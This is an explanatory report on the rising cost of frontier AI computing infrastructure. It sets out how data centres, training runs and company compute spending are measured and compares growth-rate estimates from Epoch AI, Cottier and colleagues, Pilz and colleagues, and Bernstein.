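# Why the cost of computing infrastructure for frontier AI keeps rising

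## What is being built, and how its cost is counted

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at the time of its release. Companies produce these models in training runs, which use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Chips wired together for one task form a cluster, and clusters are housed in data centres. The largest of these sites now cost tens of billions of dollars each. Builders can take one from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits. Explaining why the cost keeps rising involves engineering, prices and loans, but also how the cost is counted, because companies, journalists and researchers use "cost" for quite different sums.

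### The parts of a site

Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one AI data centre if they are close together (within about 10 km, as a rule of thumb), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run chips specialised for AI. AI data centres differ from ordinary ones in the work they do. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager contrasted a traditional site, which runs millions of separate applications for many customers, with one that is "running one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware".

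Most of the design follows from that one job. During training the chips divide the calculation among themselves and have to keep exchanging results, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026) gives their price as $25,000 to $40,000 each. Several GPUs share a server with ordinary processors, memory and storage, and the servers slot into tall metal cabinets called racks. At Fairwater, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, each rack holds 72 Nvidia GPUs, linked so fast that they behave like one giant chip, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*. More cables and switches join racks into pods and pods into a cluster. Longer cables add delay, so Microsoft put the racks on two storeys, where each is close to racks above or below it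 as well as beside it. A separate storage building, as long as five football fields, supplies the cluster with data.

All this hardware gives off more heat than moving air can carry away, so pipes bring cold liquid into the servers. At Fairwater, 172 fans, each 20 feet across, cool the water before it recirculates. The racks are so heavy that they stand on concrete slabs instead of the raised floors used in older data centres. Around the hall are cooling units, backup generators (usually diesel), and a substation, where grid power enters the site. These make a data centre recognisable from orbit, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts look for them. Fairwater covers 315 acres and took 26.5 million pounds of structural steel and 120 miles of underground power cable.

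People give the size of a data centre in watts of either IT power, which counts only the computers, or facility power, which adds cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at sites run by the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. The size of a "one-gigawatt data centre" therefore depends on which measure is used. (A gigawatt is one billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and network and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. Per gigawatt of facility power, its estimate is typically about $30 billion.

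### The parties

One campus at Abilene, Texas, involves nearly every kind of company in the build-out. OpenAI uses the chips there but does not own them. It buys computing from Oracle, which rents the data centre from a developer called Crusoe (Hemmadi, 2025, *Crusoe lands US$11.6B in financing for OpenAI's biggest data centre*). Oracle is one of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, along with Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The technology news site TechSpot reported that Oracle committed about $40 billion to Nvidia chips, and The Decoder reported that it leased the site for 15 years.

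A developer finds land and power and constructs the buildings. Crusoe (2025) did so in a $15 billion joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. JPMorgan lent $9.6 billion. The campus includes 300 megawatts (MW) of its own generating capacity, according to *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), a notice from Blue Owl's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis.

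Chip makers sometimes get involved in leasing data centers as well as selling chips. When Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to about 2 gigawatts, Nvidia reportedly paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped it look for another tenant, to keep a rival's hardware out of the new halls (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*, citing Bloomberg). Microsoft later agreed to lease about 700 megawatts next door (The Decoder, *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*).

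Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave leases at least 70 MW in Denton, Texas, from the developer Core Scientific, according to Glenn Lockwood's public list of AI data centres. In August 2026, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan, arranged by JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG, to buy equipment for its customers' contracts (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). A neocloud can thus buy chips with borrowed money, house them in a building it leases, and rent them to another company.

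Chains like these make double counting easy. OpenAI's payments to Oracle have to cover Oracle's chips and rent, and the rent has to cover the venture's construction loans. Adding OpenAI's contract to Oracle's chip order and Crusoe's building budget therefore counts the same chips and buildings twice.

### Four figures for one cluster

Even without double counting, there is no agreed price for Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the cost at $31.2 billion for 824 MW of IT power, while the reported figures of $40 billion for chips and $15 billion for buildings add up to $55 billion. Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site, whatever its owner paid, and the $40 billion was a commitment reported while the campus was still under construction. Neither total is a final cost, and the gap between them is a reason to be cautious about any single price.

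Both figures are attempts to measure the purchase price, which can be defined narrowly (chips, servers and network) or broadly (adding the building, land and grid works). The purchase price shows how much money a company must find before it can start, and it is the figure to compare with the price of a dam or a railway.

The cost of one training run is a much smaller sum, because the owner still has the chips when the run ends. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, charge a run only with the value that its hardware loses in the meantime. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out. Cottier and colleagues let the value shrink by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves about 72% of it after twelve months, and for a short run the sum comes down to this:

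amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they work, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 × ln 10, the yearly rate at which the hardware loses value. The value per chip includes its share of the server and network, and electricity is added separately. The method gives a cost of about $40 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while buying the hardware cost about $800 million.

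The $40 million covers only GPT-4's final training run. Including experiments and failed attempts, the amortised hardware cost of developing the model was about $90 million. Pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of total development cost for the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined closely. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average as amortised ones, so two different "training costs" for the same model may only reflect whether the hardware was priced as owned or rented.

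Total cost of ownership is roughly what a site must earn each year to cover its costs. An analyst multiplies the purchase price by a capital recovery factor, which converts it into equal annual payments that replace the equipment as it ages and give investors their return, then adds running costs such as electricity, staff and maintenance. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and network and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer, and arrives at $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of IT power, or $8.5 billion for a gigawatt. The result depends heavily on a guess about how long the hardware will stay useful. A gigawatt costs about $13 billion a year if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

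The last measure is a company's total capital expenditure, or capex, which is everything it spends in a year on long-lived assets at all its sites. It combines spending on clusters already running with spending on land for clusters that will open years later. A rented building may not appear in it as a purchase, because the developer paid for the construction.

A hypothetical company illustrates the differences. It opens a cluster with 100 MW of IT power after paying $2.6 billion for chips, servers and networking and $1.2 billion for the building and its power supply. That year it spends $20 billion across all its projects. It then trains one model on the whole cluster for 90 days.

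| Measure | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company's total capex | all projects, one year | $20 billion |
| Purchase price of the cluster and its building | $2.6 billion + $1.2 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Yearly total cost of ownership | 0.24 × $2.6 billion + 0.13 × $1.2 billion + $70 million running costs | $850 million |
| Amortised cost of the run | $2.6 billion × 90/365 × 0.32 + $15 million electricity | about $220 million |

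The top figure is about 90 times the bottom one, and a headline writer could truthfully call any of the four "what the company spends on AI". Comparisons over time or between companies are valid only if they use the same row.

### Larger, dearer, or over budget

In everyday use, "escalation" means any rise in cost. Cost engineers use the word more narrowly. *Economic Escalation*, a glossary entry from the US Department of Energy, limits it to rises in the unit price of labour, material or equipment, and separates it from scope growth, delay and poor management. People discussing AI usually use the wide sense, which doesn't distinguish between a company building more, paying more for the same thing, and spending more than it said it would.

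The effect of greater scale is easiest to see at Abilene. In October 2024 Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion venture there for "200+ MW". Seven months later the figure was $15 billion for 1.2 gigawatts, because the plan had grown from two buildings to eight, not because of overruns. The price per building did rise a little, from $1.7 billion for the first two to about $1.9 billion for the next six. It is unclear from the announcements whether more expensive labour, the on-site power plant or something else accounts for this rise. Per megawatt, the later plan looks about a quarter cheaper, but that is almost certainly because the two announcements count power differently, the trap described above. Epoch AI puts each building at 103 MW of IT power and 147 MW of facility power, so "200+ MW" matches the computers in two buildings, while "1.2 gigawatts" matches eight buildings with their cooling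 and losses.

Price increases are harder to establish because the product keeps changing. *Inflation and Escalation Best Practices for Cost Analysis* (2017), from the US Defense Department's cost office, OSD CAPE, gives the example of an office machine that costs $100 until a more capable $200 model replaces it. Buyers then spend twice as much per machine, although neither model's price has risen. The same problem arises with every generation of AI chips. A cluster can become more expensive per chip while becoming cheaper per calculation, so any claim that prices rose needs to specify the unit.

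*Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) defines cost overrun as the amount by which actual cost exceeds estimated cost, measured in constant prices and against a consistent baseline. By this definition, a company that never stated a budget therefore cannot have an overrun, however much it spends.

In an invented project where all three happen, a developer budgets $1 billion for a 100 MW building, then doubles the plan to 200 MW before work starts. Prices across the economy then rise by 10%, and the final bill is $2.64 billion. The extra 100 MW at the old price accounts for $1 billion of the increase. Inflation of 10% on the doubled project adds $200 million, which brings the expected bill to $2.2 billion. The remaining $440 million is overrun, equal to 20% of the expected bill.

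The dollar amount each step adds depends a little on the order of the steps, since inflation applied before the doubling would add only $100 million. The ratios are the same in any order and multiply to 2 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 2.64.

The size of the overrun depends heavily on the baseline. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure from the budget at the time of the decision to build. If the developer's board approved the 200 MW plan as a fresh decision, with a budget of $2 billion, the overrun is 20%. If the board approved only the original building and the plan grew afterwards, the overrun is 140% in constant prices, or 164% without adjusting for inflation. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept other baselines for other purposes, such as the contract price for judging a builder's performance, but they object to mixing baselines.

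Rising prices can also cause budget overruns. The Defense Department's handbook gives the example of an aircraft that costs $100 million today and will be delivered in five years. A planner who assumes general inflation of 2% a year budgets $110.4 million. If aircraft prices rise by 3% a year, the bill is $115.9 million, 5% over budget, even without waste or design changes. A data-centre budget can go wrong in the same way if it assumes general inflation for transformers or memory chips.

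Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that neither the estimated nor the actual cost of a project typically includes financing. A data centre built on loans can therefore open a year late and exactly on budget by this definition, yet cost its owners considerably more than they planned because of the extra interest.

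## How fast the cost of training runs and clusters has grown

Among the figures described as the cost of AI, the amortised cost of a training run has the longest record, which Cottier and colleagues traced back to 2016. They started from a database of 796 notable machine-learning models and kept those released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 whose training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in the run) they could estimate. They then selected the 41 models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at the time of their release. Developers rarely publish what a run cost, so the researchers estimated it in three ways.

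### Reconstructing the cost of a run

Their main method, the amortised one described earlier, starts from the price of a bare chip. Judging by three generations of Nvidia hardware, a complete server costs about 1.64 times as much as its chips, and the network that joins servers into a cluster multiplies the cost by a further 1.23. The value then falls by about 28% a year until training begins. An Nvidia A100, for example, sold for about $15,000 in 2020, or about $30,000 with its share of server and network. A year later, that hardware was worth about $22,000, and 90 days of training would have used up about $1,700 of that. A 90-day run on ten thousand of these chips would therefore cost about $17 million, on hardware bought for $300 million.

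The researchers estimated the cost of electricity by multiplying the chips' rated power by the share they typically draw (75% for GPUs), the overhead for cooling, the hours of the run and the average industrial price. Google's chip costs were harder to estimate because it trains models on its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which it doesn't sell. Cottier and colleagues valued a TPU at about $5,000, the geometric mean of its probable manufacturing cost and the price of an Nvidia chip with similar performance. Nineteen of the 41 estimates depend on this rough estimate of the TPU's value.

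The cloud method is simpler. It multiplies chip-hours by the hourly rent at the most likely provider (Google Cloud for Google's laboratories, Microsoft's Azure for OpenAI) around the time of training. The researchers asked providers for quotes and found that large customers often pay far less than the list price, so they used the rate for a three-year commitment. They could apply this method to 36 models.

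Only the third method includes staff pay. It took so much work that they applied it to just four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. They multiplied the compute of the final training run, by 2.2 in the middle case, to cover experiments and failed attempts. To estimate pay, they counted the people credited on each model, assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on it, and valued a full-time year at about $330,000 including equity. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of development cost, electricity 2% to 6%, and staff pay the rest. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the hardware cost rose from $4 million to $90 million and the number of contributors from 25 to 284. Total staff pay grew about as fast as the hardware cost, so its share of development cost barely changed.

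The cost of a final training run, estimated by the main method, grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling every nine months. Estimates based on cloud prices grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year (2.1 to 3.1). On average, AI chips accounted for 44% of the cost, the rest of the server for 29%, the network for 17% and electricity for 9%.

Any single estimate could be far off. Cottier and colleagues think their amortised costs are accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, and five for those trained on TPUs. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, which provides a check on the estimates, implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with $700,000 by the main method and $1.5 million by the cloud method. But if the estimates are off by the same factor every year, the growth rate is unaffected, so it is more reliable than any single cost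 estimate. When the researchers tried faster and slower depreciation, the costs changed by 10% to 15% but the growth rate barely changed.

The growth rate of 2.4-fold a year comes from a sample that stops at the end of 2023, and Epoch AI has since added newer models. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, cost about $50 million to train, little more than the $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a year after Llama 3.1-405B, cost about $500 million. If the cost of the most expensive run had kept growing 2.4-fold a year after GPT-4, it would have reached about $300 million by then. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cost grew threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the current growth of training costs at 3.5-fold a year.

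### Why cheaper computing has not lowered the bill

Over the same years computing became much cheaper, and simple arithmetic connects the two trends. The cost of a run is the amount of compute divided by the compute that a dollar buys. The growth rates therefore divide as well:

yearly growth in cost ≈ yearly growth in compute ÷ yearly growth in price-performance

According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Dividing 5 by 1.49 implies that training costs grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold that Epoch AI reports. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold for compute growth, which would put cost growth between 2.7- and 4.0-fold a year.

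Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in price-performance gives only an approximate growth in cost, because the two trends don't cover quite the same hardware or years. The compute trend starts in 2020, while the price-performance trend starts in 2023 and covers the average dollar spent on AI chips, including chips that will never train a frontier model. Price-performance also improves much less smoothly than a yearly rate implies. Epoch AI found that it was nearly flat until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled, as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over most new spending. Five times the compute costs five times as much in a year when price-performance is flat, but two and a half times as much in a year when it doubles.

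A longer record suggests that the figure of 1.49 is ordinary, unlike the fivefold growth in compute. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), which covers the mid-2000s to 2025, the speed of these chips in 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI training, doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled about every five years. Together these rates imply that speed per dollar improved about 1.4-fold a year.

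Training costs keep rising because each new run is so much larger than the last. The price of a given training run has not gone up. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶, so Grok 4 used 24 times the compute for 12.5 times the money. At Grok 4's cost per operation, GPT-4's training run would have come to about $21 million, roughly half its actual cost. Companies could have held total spending steady by letting compute grow by only 49% a year, and still trained a better model each year. The cost of using models has fallen far faster than the cost of training a given model. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has dropped by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

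Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the pattern a classic Jevons paradox, but the comparison is only partly right. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, since people would find more uses for cheaper power. In a Jevons paradox the fall in price causes the extra use, and the timing of the AI boom doesn't fit that well. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when price-performance was hardly improving. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, even though Blackwell chips improved price-performance in that period.

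A better explanation for the expansion is that companies found large models worth far more than they had expected. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just come out, and larger training runs had so far reliably produced better models. Lower prices made the expansion cheaper than it would otherwise have been, but that doesn't mean they caused it.

### The price of the largest clusters

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a separate dataset that covers the purchase price of whole clusters. They ran automated web searches over successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract cluster names and chip counts, and checked the results by hand. They included about 500 systems that had AI chips, stood on a single campus and reached at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine of the day. They calculated growth rates from the 57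 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating.

If a cluster's owner had published its cost, the researchers used that figure. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the chip price, then by 1.64 for servers and 1.23 for networking, the same factors Cottier and colleagues used. They then subtracted 15% because large buyers negotiate discounts. If each chip cost $20,000, for example, a cluster of 200,000 chips would cost about $6.9 billion. All costs are in January 2025 dollars and exclude the building, its power supply and electricity.

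On this measure, the cost of a leading cluster grew 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and 2025 (90% interval 1.8 to 2.1). The leader in 2019 was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that was built for scientific research and cost about $200 million. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, needed about 300 MW of power and cost an estimated $7 billion in hardware.

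In the same dataset, the number of chips in leading clusters rose 1.6-fold a year. Since total cost rose 1.9-fold a year, the cost per chip rose roughly 1.2-fold a year. The increase in chip numbers accounts for nearly three quarters of the growth in cost, and more expensive chips account for the rest. Performance per chip also rose 1.6-fold a year, so total performance grew 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar about 1.3-fold.

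Pilz and colleagues estimate that the true cost is within a factor of about three of their figure in 90% of cases. For Colossus, that means a range of about $2 billion to $22 billion. Most of the published costs are for government machines, and governments tend to get better prices than companies do. The flat 15% discount is a compromise that probably fits few buyers exactly.

The government machines also affect the cost trend, because they dominated the early part of the list and their budgets grew slowly. The most expensive, Frontier and El Capitan in the United States, cost about $600 million each. Performance grew 2.7-fold a year among leading company clusters and 1.9-fold among public ones, so the cost of companies' clusters has probably grown somewhat faster than the overall trend of 1.9-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to a cycle in which larger clusters produced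 models that attracted more users, and the users attracted more investment.

Their study ends in early 2025. The best public evidence for the period since then is Epoch AI's record of the largest single site, which measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Colossus took the record in September 2024 with 100,000. Epoch AI lists an Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, at 300,000 in June 2025, and Meta's Prometheus at 760,000 in May 2026. From September 2024 to May 2026, the record grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. By November 2026 the largest known site was Colossus 2, built by xAI's successor SpaceXAI, with 1.5 million.

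The trend is fitted to only ten record-holders, whose sizes and opening dates are estimates. To test how much this matters, Epoch AI randomly shifted the data a thousand times and refitted the trend each time. Most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3- and 5.1-fold a year.

Computing capacity has grown faster than cost. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold a year. Capacity has grown faster, at 3.3-fold a year, because chips now do more work per watt. Epoch AI assumes the same cost per watt for every site, so its cost estimate for the largest site grows at the same rate as power. The 2.3-fold rate is therefore the better guide to spending, which would grow faster still if the cost per watt rose.

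A rough comparison of two sites suggests faster growth. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion when it reached 1.1 GW of power capacity and about 700,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. By Epoch AI's usual split, about $24 billion of that would be for servers and networking, more than three times the $7 billion for Colossus a year earlier. The uncertainty about Colossus alone could explain the whole difference between threefold and 2.3-fold growth, so the comparison can't show which is right. Both are above the 1.9-fold growth of the earlier period.

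### What AI companies spend on computing

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so its cost is a recurring expense. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which is close to $40 billion a year. That quarter's spending was about 23 times the $433 million it spent in all of 2023. Epoch AI puts the growth in spending at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

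OpenAI started from a higher base. In its *New AI Companies Data Hub*, Epoch AI expected the company's cloud bill for 2025 to exceed $15 billion, and it reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to annual figures that Epoch AI took from the company's disclosures. Spending and power capacity have thus grown at about the same rate, which lends the threefold figure some support.

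These bills cover much more than training frontier models. Based on press reports of Anthropic's own projections, Epoch AI puts the company's 2025 spending at about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Serving costs rise with the number of customers, who also bring in revenue, so a company's compute bill can quadruple because its product sells well, even if it trains nothing larger. The research share also covers many experiments besides the final run. A rental bill is closest to the yearly total cost of ownership described earlier, plus the owner's profit.

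### Why the rates disagree

The estimates of annual growth range from 1.9-fold to fourfold. Compounded over five years, the lower rate multiplies a cost by about 25 and the higher rate by about 1,000.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of a leading cluster | 2019–2025 | 1.9× | Pilz and colleagues |
| IT power of the largest site | from mid-2024 | 2.3× | Epoch AI |
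| Amortised cost of a final training run | 2016–2023 | 2.4× | Cottier and colleagues |
| Purchase price of the hardware used for such runs | 2016–2023 | 2.5× | Cottier and colleagues |
| OpenAI's compute spending | to 2026 | 3× | Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | from August 2024 | 3.3× | Epoch AI |
| Cost of a frontier training run | as of November 2026 | 3.5× | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 2023–2026 | 4× | Epoch AI |

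Pilz and colleagues offer two reasons why their 1.9 is below the 2.4 of Cottier and colleagues. The first is that training runs have been getting longer, by about 1.4-fold a year. This is a real difference between the measures, because a longer run uses up more of a cluster's value even if the cluster costs the same. The second is the growing cost of research staff, but they seem mistaken about this, because the 2.4 covers only hardware and electricity. Staff pay appears only in the separate analysis of four models.

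Longer runs can't be the whole explanation either. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the purchase price of the hardware behind each model, which does not depend on how long the run lasted, and found that it grew 2.5-fold a year. The more likely cause is the choice of machines and the starting date, because a series that starts from a very low base will grow faster. The cluster series begins with a $200 million supercomputer that the US government built for general science. The model series begins in 2016, when a run could rank among the ten largest in the world on a tiny budget. One of those runs, for an image-recognition model called PolyNet from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, cost about $600.

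The choice of models also affects the estimate. If Cottier and colleagues leave out the models trained on TPUs, whose prices they had to guess, their growth factor rises from 2.4 to about 3.0. That closes roughly half of the gap to Epoch AI's current 3.5, even with the same dates. Epoch AI's compute figure also covers only language models and starts in 2020, while the older sample includes image models and game-playing systems, on which developers have since spent comparatively little. Growth has probably sped up, given the jump to Grok 4, but the two samples differ too much for a comparison of 2.4 with 3.5 to show by how much.

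All of these figures are based on limited data. The clusters that Pilz and colleagues found hold only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power, and coverage ranges from 43% of Meta's capacity to none of Apple's. Epoch AI's site records are more complete, covering an estimated 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites by September 2026, but satellite images and permits mostly reveal power and cooling, so analysts usually have to infer the chips. A site's size also doesn't show how large a training run it hosted, because between 2019 and 2025 the largest company clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest known runs required.

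Estimates of each company's computing capacity are no more certain. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, its analysts estimate OpenAI's capacity from the yearly power figures and the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably uses. The estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranged from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between its own research and its cloud customers. Epoch AI's model-by-model list of training costs ends with Grok 4 in July 2025, so it has no estimate for any frontier model released in 2026.

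## Chips, memory and servers

Most of the money spent on a data centre goes on hardware that becomes outdated long before the building does. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American site owned and operated by a hyperscaler costs $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power. Servers account for 60% of that cost, and running the site accounts for only $0.9 billion. The estimate assumes that every server is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs.

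### Turning a price into a yearly cost

The capital recovery factor that spreads the purchase price over the years comes from a standard formula:

capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where r is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require and n is the life of the equipment in years. Banks use the same formula to work out equal payments on a mortgage. If a $100 machine lasts three years and its investors require 9%, the factor is 0.395, so the machine has to earn $39.50 a year. In the first year, $9 of that is the investors' return and $30.50 repays what they put in. The return shrinks as the unpaid balance falls, so nearly all of the last payment is repayment. Over three years the $100 machine has to bring in about $118.50.

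Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and network, which is consistent with a 9% return and a life of five and a half years. At the same return, its factor of 0.13 for buildings corresponds to a life of about 14 years. These factors give the following breakdown for one gigawatt, with the split between servers and network calculated from the servers' 60% share.

| Part | Purchase price | Factor | Yearly cost |
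|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | about $21 billion | 0.24 | $5.0 billion |
| Network | about $5 billion | 0.24 | $1.2 billion |
| Buildings, land, utility works | $12 billion | 0.13 | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity, upkeep, taxes, staff | none | none | $0.9 billion |

The rows add up to $8.7 billion instead of $8.5 billion, which could be due to rounding. Electricity is about $0.6 billion of the running costs. Hardware is about two thirds of the purchase price but nearly three quarters of the yearly cost, because the owner has to replace it sooner than the rest.

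In this formula, the yearly cost also depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. At a 9% return, a three-year life raises the hardware factor from 0.24 to about 0.40, and a seven-year life lowers it to about 0.20. Multiplying each factor by $26 billion and adding the other $2.3 billion a year gives yearly costs of roughly $12.5 billion and $7.4 billion, respectively, close to Epoch AI's own figures of $13 billion and $7 billion. The upfront cost is $38 billion in both cases.

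Some evidence suggests that AI chips have a long useful life. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November 2026 that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying this, and rents that rise in a shortage can fall when it ends. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein also expect operators to run chips for as long as they can while computing is scarce. But they add that an operator who can't get more power or space may have to retire old GPUs to make room for new ones. An old chip can therefore be worth replacing while it still works, because a newer one would earn more from the same electricity.

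### Why the estimates run from $35 billion to $50 billion

Published figures for the cost of one gigawatt differ by $15 billion, partly because they use different units. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Its current figure is $38 billion, but nearly all of that 14% drop comes from a change of unit. The newer figure is per gigawatt of IT power, which Epoch AI defines more broadly to include the switches between servers. Epoch AI takes IT power to be 1.14 times server power, so the older estimate works out to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Per gigawatt of facility power, Epoch AI gave about $30 billion both times.

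Bernstein estimated in November 2025 that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $35 billion, as Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Each GB200 rack accounts for $5.9 million, of which $3.4 million is for computing hardware and $2.5 million for the rack's share of buildings, power equipment and cooling. At that price, $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks. The gigawatt is facility power, since Bernstein assumes that racks draw about 78% of a site's electricity. On that basis, Bernstein and Epoch AI give almost the same figure for hardware, around $20 billion, but Bernstein allows about $15 billion for the building and its equipment, while Epoch AI allows about $9 billion.

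Bernstein's analysts then priced the next generation, Vera Rubin, which combines Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera processors. Their June 2026 note, which Bu Shuqing summarises in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, puts the cost at $47.3 billion per gigawatt, made up of 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each and $15 billion of physical infrastructure. The note puts a gigawatt of Blackwell at $40.5 billion, $5.5 billion more than seven months earlier. The allowance for buildings had barely changed, so the increase came from the racks, probably because memory became more expensive.

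Young Liu, chairman of the Taiwanese server assembler Foxconn, also gave a figure of $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Liu's rack count, rack price and electricity bill are identical to Bernstein's, so the two figures are almost certainly the same estimate and neither confirms the other.

In October 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost at $50 billion, including land, power, the building and all the equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. Nvidia had already quoted $50–60 billion in 2025, when Bernstein's analysts suspected that the company had more expensive future generations in mind. Bernstein's own estimate for Rubin is now within $3 billion of Huang's figure.

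| Estimate | Chips | Stated cost | A gigawatt of | Cost per gigawatt of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | mixed | $44 billion | server power | about $30 billion |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Blackwell | $38 billion | IT power | about $30 billion |
| Bernstein, November 2025 | Blackwell | $35 billion | facility power | $35 billion |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | Blackwell | $40.5 billion | facility power | $40.5 billion |
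| Bernstein and Foxconn, 2026 | Vera Rubin | $47 billion | facility power | $47 billion |
| Nvidia, October 2026 | unspecified | $50 billion | unspecified | unknown |

The gap between Epoch AI and the others is wider in the last column than in the stated costs. Epoch AI uses a single cost per watt because the price of AI chips per watt has been almost flat over time. Bernstein's $47.3 billion for Rubin is equivalent to roughly $60 billion per gigawatt of IT power, compared with Epoch AI's $38 billion. If Bernstein is right, the price per watt is no longer flat, and Epoch AI's cost estimates for sites that fill up with Rubin racks will be much too low.

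### Dearer racks, cheaper computing

Moving from Blackwell to Rubin raises the cost per rack and per gigawatt but lowers the cost per calculation. Bernstein's figures imply that a Blackwell rack costs about $4.3 million in mid-2026, so a Rubin rack at $9.1 million costs 2.1 times as much. A Rubin rack also draws more power, 220 kilowatts compared with roughly 130, so a gigawatt holds 40% fewer racks. The cost of racks per gigawatt therefore rises from about $25.5 billion to $32.3 billion, or 27%. Infrastructure still costs $15 billion, so the cost of the whole site rises by 17%.

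Each Rubin rack does 3.5 times as many 8-bit calculations per second as a Blackwell rack, so a gigawatt of Rubin does 2.1 times as many even with 40% fewer racks. Because that gigawatt costs 1.17 times as much, each dollar buys 1.8 times as much computing. A company that wanted only as much computing as a gigawatt of Blackwell provides could therefore buy it with Rubin for about 44% less.

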